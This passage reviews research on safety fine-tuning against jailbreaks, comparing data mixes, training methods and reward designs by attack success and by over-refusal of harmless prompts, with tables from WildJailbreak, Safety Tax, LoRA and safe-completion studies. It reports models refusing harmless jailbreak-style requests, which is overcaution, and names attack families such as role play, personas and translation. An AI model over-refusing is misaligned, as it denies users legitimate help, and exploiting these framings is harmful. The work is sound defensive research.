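The WildJailbreak dataset tackles over-refusal by pairing attacks with harmless prompts of similar form. To build it, Jiang, Rao and colleagues, in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), extracted 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. Language models then rewrote plain requests using combinations of these tactics, which produced a dataset with four parts:

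| | Harmful, with refusals | Harmless, with helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts | 82,728 | 78,706 |

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on about 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of the dataset. The full mix used 50,000 examples from each part. DAN, in the table below, is a separate collection of human-written jailbreak templates.

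| Safety data added | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful parts | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Both plain parts | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Both jailbreak-style parts | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
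| Harmful jailbreak-style part only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

Without the harmless parts, the model refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. XSTest hardly registered the change.

The 300,000 general instructions did not prevent this either. Ordinary conversations did limit over-refusal in the past-tense experiment, but the harmless requests in that test were apparently in their usual wording. Ordinary data seems to limit over-refusal only for requests in ordinary wording, so training also needs harmless examples in the forms that attackers use.

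Adding the harmless look-alikes to the harmful jailbreak-style training prompts also cut the attack success rate of the DAN prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. The look-alikes contain no refusals, so the improvement can't come from more practice at refusing. The model may have learned to judge a prompt by what it asks for instead of how it looks.

General ability barely declined. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29. The harmless jailbreak-style test had only 250 prompts, made by the same process as the training data, so the 1.6% figure may be too low for other prompts that resemble attacks.

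Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, had less success with the same kind of data. They started from Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already safety-trained, and sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak attacks. Of these attacks, 2,388 worked on some attempts but not all. They trained the model on half of those 2,388, paired with its own safe answers.

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
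|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest attacks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The second row is a control with the same amount of training, so fine-tuning in itself explains only a small part of the rise in refusals. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes to the training data reversed much of that rise but increased ASR by three points. Training on the hardest attacks instead of random ones made the model safer, but also more likely to refuse the harmless look-alikes. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, did worse. Its refusal rate on the look-alikes rose from 14.3% to 90.0% after training on the hardest attacks, and was still 66.2% when the training data included look-alikes.

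One experiment used about 1,200 harmless look-alikes and the other used 50,000. Before safety training, Jiang and colleagues' model refused almost none of these prompts, while Llama 3 8B already refused more than a fifth. The experiments also used different judges, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

### Does the type of attack change the price?

If a model learns to refuse a whole form of input, the price depends on how many people use that form for harmless purposes. Role play, translation and code have countless harmless uses, while almost nobody ends an ordinary request with a string of optimized gibberish. If a share $u$ of harmless requests uses the attack's form, training raises the over-refusal rate by

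$$u\,\Delta R_{\text{form}}+(1-u)\,\Delta R_{\text{other}}$$

where $\Delta R_{\text{form}}$ is the rise for harmless requests in that form and $\Delta R_{\text{other}}$ is the rise for all the rest.

The argument about harmless uses concerns only added refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, but the training can add many more refusals of plain requests. If 5% of harmless requests looked like jailbreaks (an invented figure), then going by Gupta and colleagues' results, training Llama 3 8B on the hardest attacks alone would add about 29 refusals per 100 harmless requests. About 26 of those would be refusals of requests that look nothing like a jailbreak.

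Harmless requests almost never contain optimized strings, but training against these strings can still make a model refuse more harmless requests, depending on the method. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, R2D2 made Llama 3 8B refuse more harmless XSTest prompts, while the continuous methods hardly changed the refusal rate.

The evidence on the first term is strongest for role play and similar framings, which dominate WildJailbreak. For translation, the 44-language project tested harmless prompts in the same form as the attacks, and over-refusal barely rose for Llama but rose sharply for Olmo. For encodings, the experiment in *Harmful Prompt Laundering* can't isolate the effect of the form because its prompts also shared a type of story. The evidence on code mostly concerns risky-looking words rather than requests in code form.

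None of these experiments measured $u$, and none trained models for the same amount on each of several jailbreak forms and then compared how often they refused harmless requests. Training against role play plausibly has worse side effects than training against gibberish, but researchers have tested only parts of this claim.

### Changes in the answers themselves

Training can also change an answer without turning it into a refusal, because the model learns the style of the training answers along with their content. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), 65.2% of the training set's answers to borderline harmless questions end with a stock phrase hoping that the answer helps. After training on the full set, the model ended 20.0% of its safe answers to jailbreaks the same way. Models trained only on the set's safety part, or on a dataset from the TRIDENT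 project, never ended their safe answers this way.

Safety fine-tuning can spread unwelcome habits in the same way it spreads a harmless one, such as a polite closing line. After the many-shot experiment, Llama 3.1 8B explained less in long harmless conversations, and English-only DPO made another Llama model answer less often in the user's language. Refusal tests and multiple-choice exams would not detect either change.

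The same study gives hand-picked pairs of examples in which the style works well. Each pair contains a jailbreak and a harmless question with the same kind of fictional frame or stated purpose, and the model helps with the legitimate part while declining the risky part. These pairs show that the model can make the distinction, but not how often it does.

### The safety tax

Reasoning models lost the most ability in these studies. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on Qwen 32B, on 1,000 harmful questions. One version of the data had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning. They tested ability on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

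| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it cut the average benchmark score from 63.4% to 32.5%, below its level before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only seven points, but it removed only half of the harmful answers. For each percentage point of harmful answers removed, accuracy fell by about 0.52 points with the short refusals and about 0.24 with SafeChain.

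Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their design may explain much of the loss. The model learned one brief pattern of thought from the short-refusal data, which is poor practice for hard mathematics, and the safety stage apparently included no ordinary problems to offset this. They tested only direct harmful questions, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss differs between types of jailbreak.

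The loss in general ability also varied with the model. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B lost seven points on GPQA, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled its own. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, replied that most of the tax comes from changing too much of the network. They used the same kind of short-refusal data but trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a small correction:

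$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction can act in at most $r$ directions. With $r=1$, three reasoning models became about as safe as after full fine-tuning, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original ones. Full fine-tuning changed most layers of the largest model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. If a single direction largely controls refusal, nearly all of that change was unnecessary.

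Their theory, based on a simplified linear model, predicts damage roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{rank beyond what the safety task needs}}{\text{dimensions that the existing ability uses}}$$

A slightly oversized correction should therefore do less harm to a complex ability such as reasoning than to a simpler ability. As the theory predicts, LoRA was no longer effective when they tested it on a model with instruction tuning but no reasoning training. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA adds safety to instruction-tuned models while preserving their performance, so this part of the theory is still disputed.

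Other methods for reducing the safety tax change the data or the reward. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including training on filtered safety reasoning from an existing reasoning model and freezing the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and trains on them with rewards that a program can verify. *SAVeR²* defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so a model whose reasoning improves has no tax.

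*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work from before reasoning models in which RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced these losses more than the other remedies tested, but a slight drop remained. LoRA improved some reasoning scores in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's tests, so the survey's claim that such losses are inevitable is too strong.

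### Same attacks, different training method

To separate the effect of the attack from that of the training method, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods using the same 100 harmful requests and their PAIR jailbreaks. Both methods train the model to respond to the jailbreak as it already responds to the plain request.

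The first method collects the model's refusals of the plain requests and uses them as fixed answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the second, called on-policy training, the model writes a new answer $y$ to the jailbreak $\tilde x$ at each step. A frozen copy that sees only the plain request $x$ then scores every token, and training reduces the gap

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

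On gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, training on fixed answers cut the ASR of the original jailbreaks from 36% to 0%, and on-policy training cut it to 1%. But training on fixed answers also reduced the model to single-digit accuracy on GPQA, MATH-500 and a test of instruction following, and caused significantly more over-refusal. On-policy training preserved much more of the model's ability.

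The fixed-answer run used ten times the learning rate of on-policy training and nine passes through the data instead of five, so fixed answers might have done less damage with a lower learning rate and fewer passes. Every run used LoRA at rank 32, so low-rank updates alone don't prevent this damage in a reasoning model. On-policy training took about 16 hours for three models, compared with 0.3 hours for the fixed answers.

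*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the fixed-answer method with one that keeps the model's activations consistent instead of its answers. The fixed-answer method was the stronger defense, but the activation method had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests. What is kept consistent therefore affects over-refusal, even when the attacks are the same.

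### Harmless training can weaken safety

Developers who add ordinary data to protect a model's abilities face the opposite risk. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and legal questions, then tested them with five jailbreaks: an agreeable opening, a well-known persona prompt, a simpler role-play prompt, translation into Zulu and a request for an encyclopedia article.

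They compared six training objectives. Besides supervised fine-tuning and DPO, these included odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the supervised loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behavior to half the training prompts, so the model associates that behavior with being asked for it. Conditional fine-tuning marks examples with control tokens. The last objective penalizes drift from the original model.

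With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attack success rate (ASR) was nearly the same for all the training objectives, though they differed in how well the model learned the task. With 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, ASR rose most steeply under supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and was lowest under ORPO. The table shows the average ASR for Llama 3.1 8B over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

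| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Drift penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

These averages support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. On three of the four tasks, the objectives score too closely to tell apart. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning and DPO did better than inoculation prompting and the drift penalty, although the paper describes the first two as consistently more vulnerable. Averaging over amounts of training may hide differences that appear only in the longest runs, and averaging over jailbreaks hides any difference between persona prompts and translation.

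Extra safety can also come with a loss of general ability. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Vennemeyer and colleagues' ORPO model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while their model trained with inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. The training data differed slightly between objectives, because ORPO and DPO also received unsafe answers as rejected examples. DPO's weaker results suggest that those examples alone were not enough to produce ORPO's result.

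### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, reduces over-refusal by giving the model more options. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a restricted high-level answer, and a refusal with safe alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

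$$r=h\cdot s$$

Useful alternatives count towards $h$ even if the model doesn't do what the user asked. Some invented scores show what the reward favours:

| Answer to a risky request | $s$ | $h$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

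A bare refusal is now a poor choice whenever the model can help safely. But the last row scores highest, so multiplying the scores doesn't make safety a strict limit. How well the method works depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares a safe-completion model with an otherwise matched model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent, slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal gets the lowest score.

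Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than those of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, these two models differ in much more than safety training.

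OpenAI doesn't report results separately for each type of jailbreak. The method should help most against attacks that supply an innocent context, because the reward depends on what the answer contains rather than on what the user seems to want. For example, o3 refused an openly suspicious request but fully answered a neutrally worded request for the same information.

### Attack type or training recipe?

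The clearest evidence on causes comes from comparisons that change one thing at a time. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style prompts ranged from 1.6% to 54.4% when only the data mix changed. With the attacks held fixed, one training method left gpt-oss-20b usable and another ruined it, though the learning rate may partly explain the difference. The base model also matters, as the 44-language results for Llama and Olmo show. Under the same Egida recipe, Llama 70B became prone to refusing while Qwen 72B did not.

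No comparable experiment changes only the type of attack. On present evidence, the type of attack mainly affects which harmless requests are most at risk, and therefore which harmless examples the training data needs. How much damage the training does depends more on whether developers include those examples, which training method they use, and which model they start from. Losses in reasoning depend even less on attack type, since Huang and colleagues produced some of the largest losses without training on any jailbreaks.
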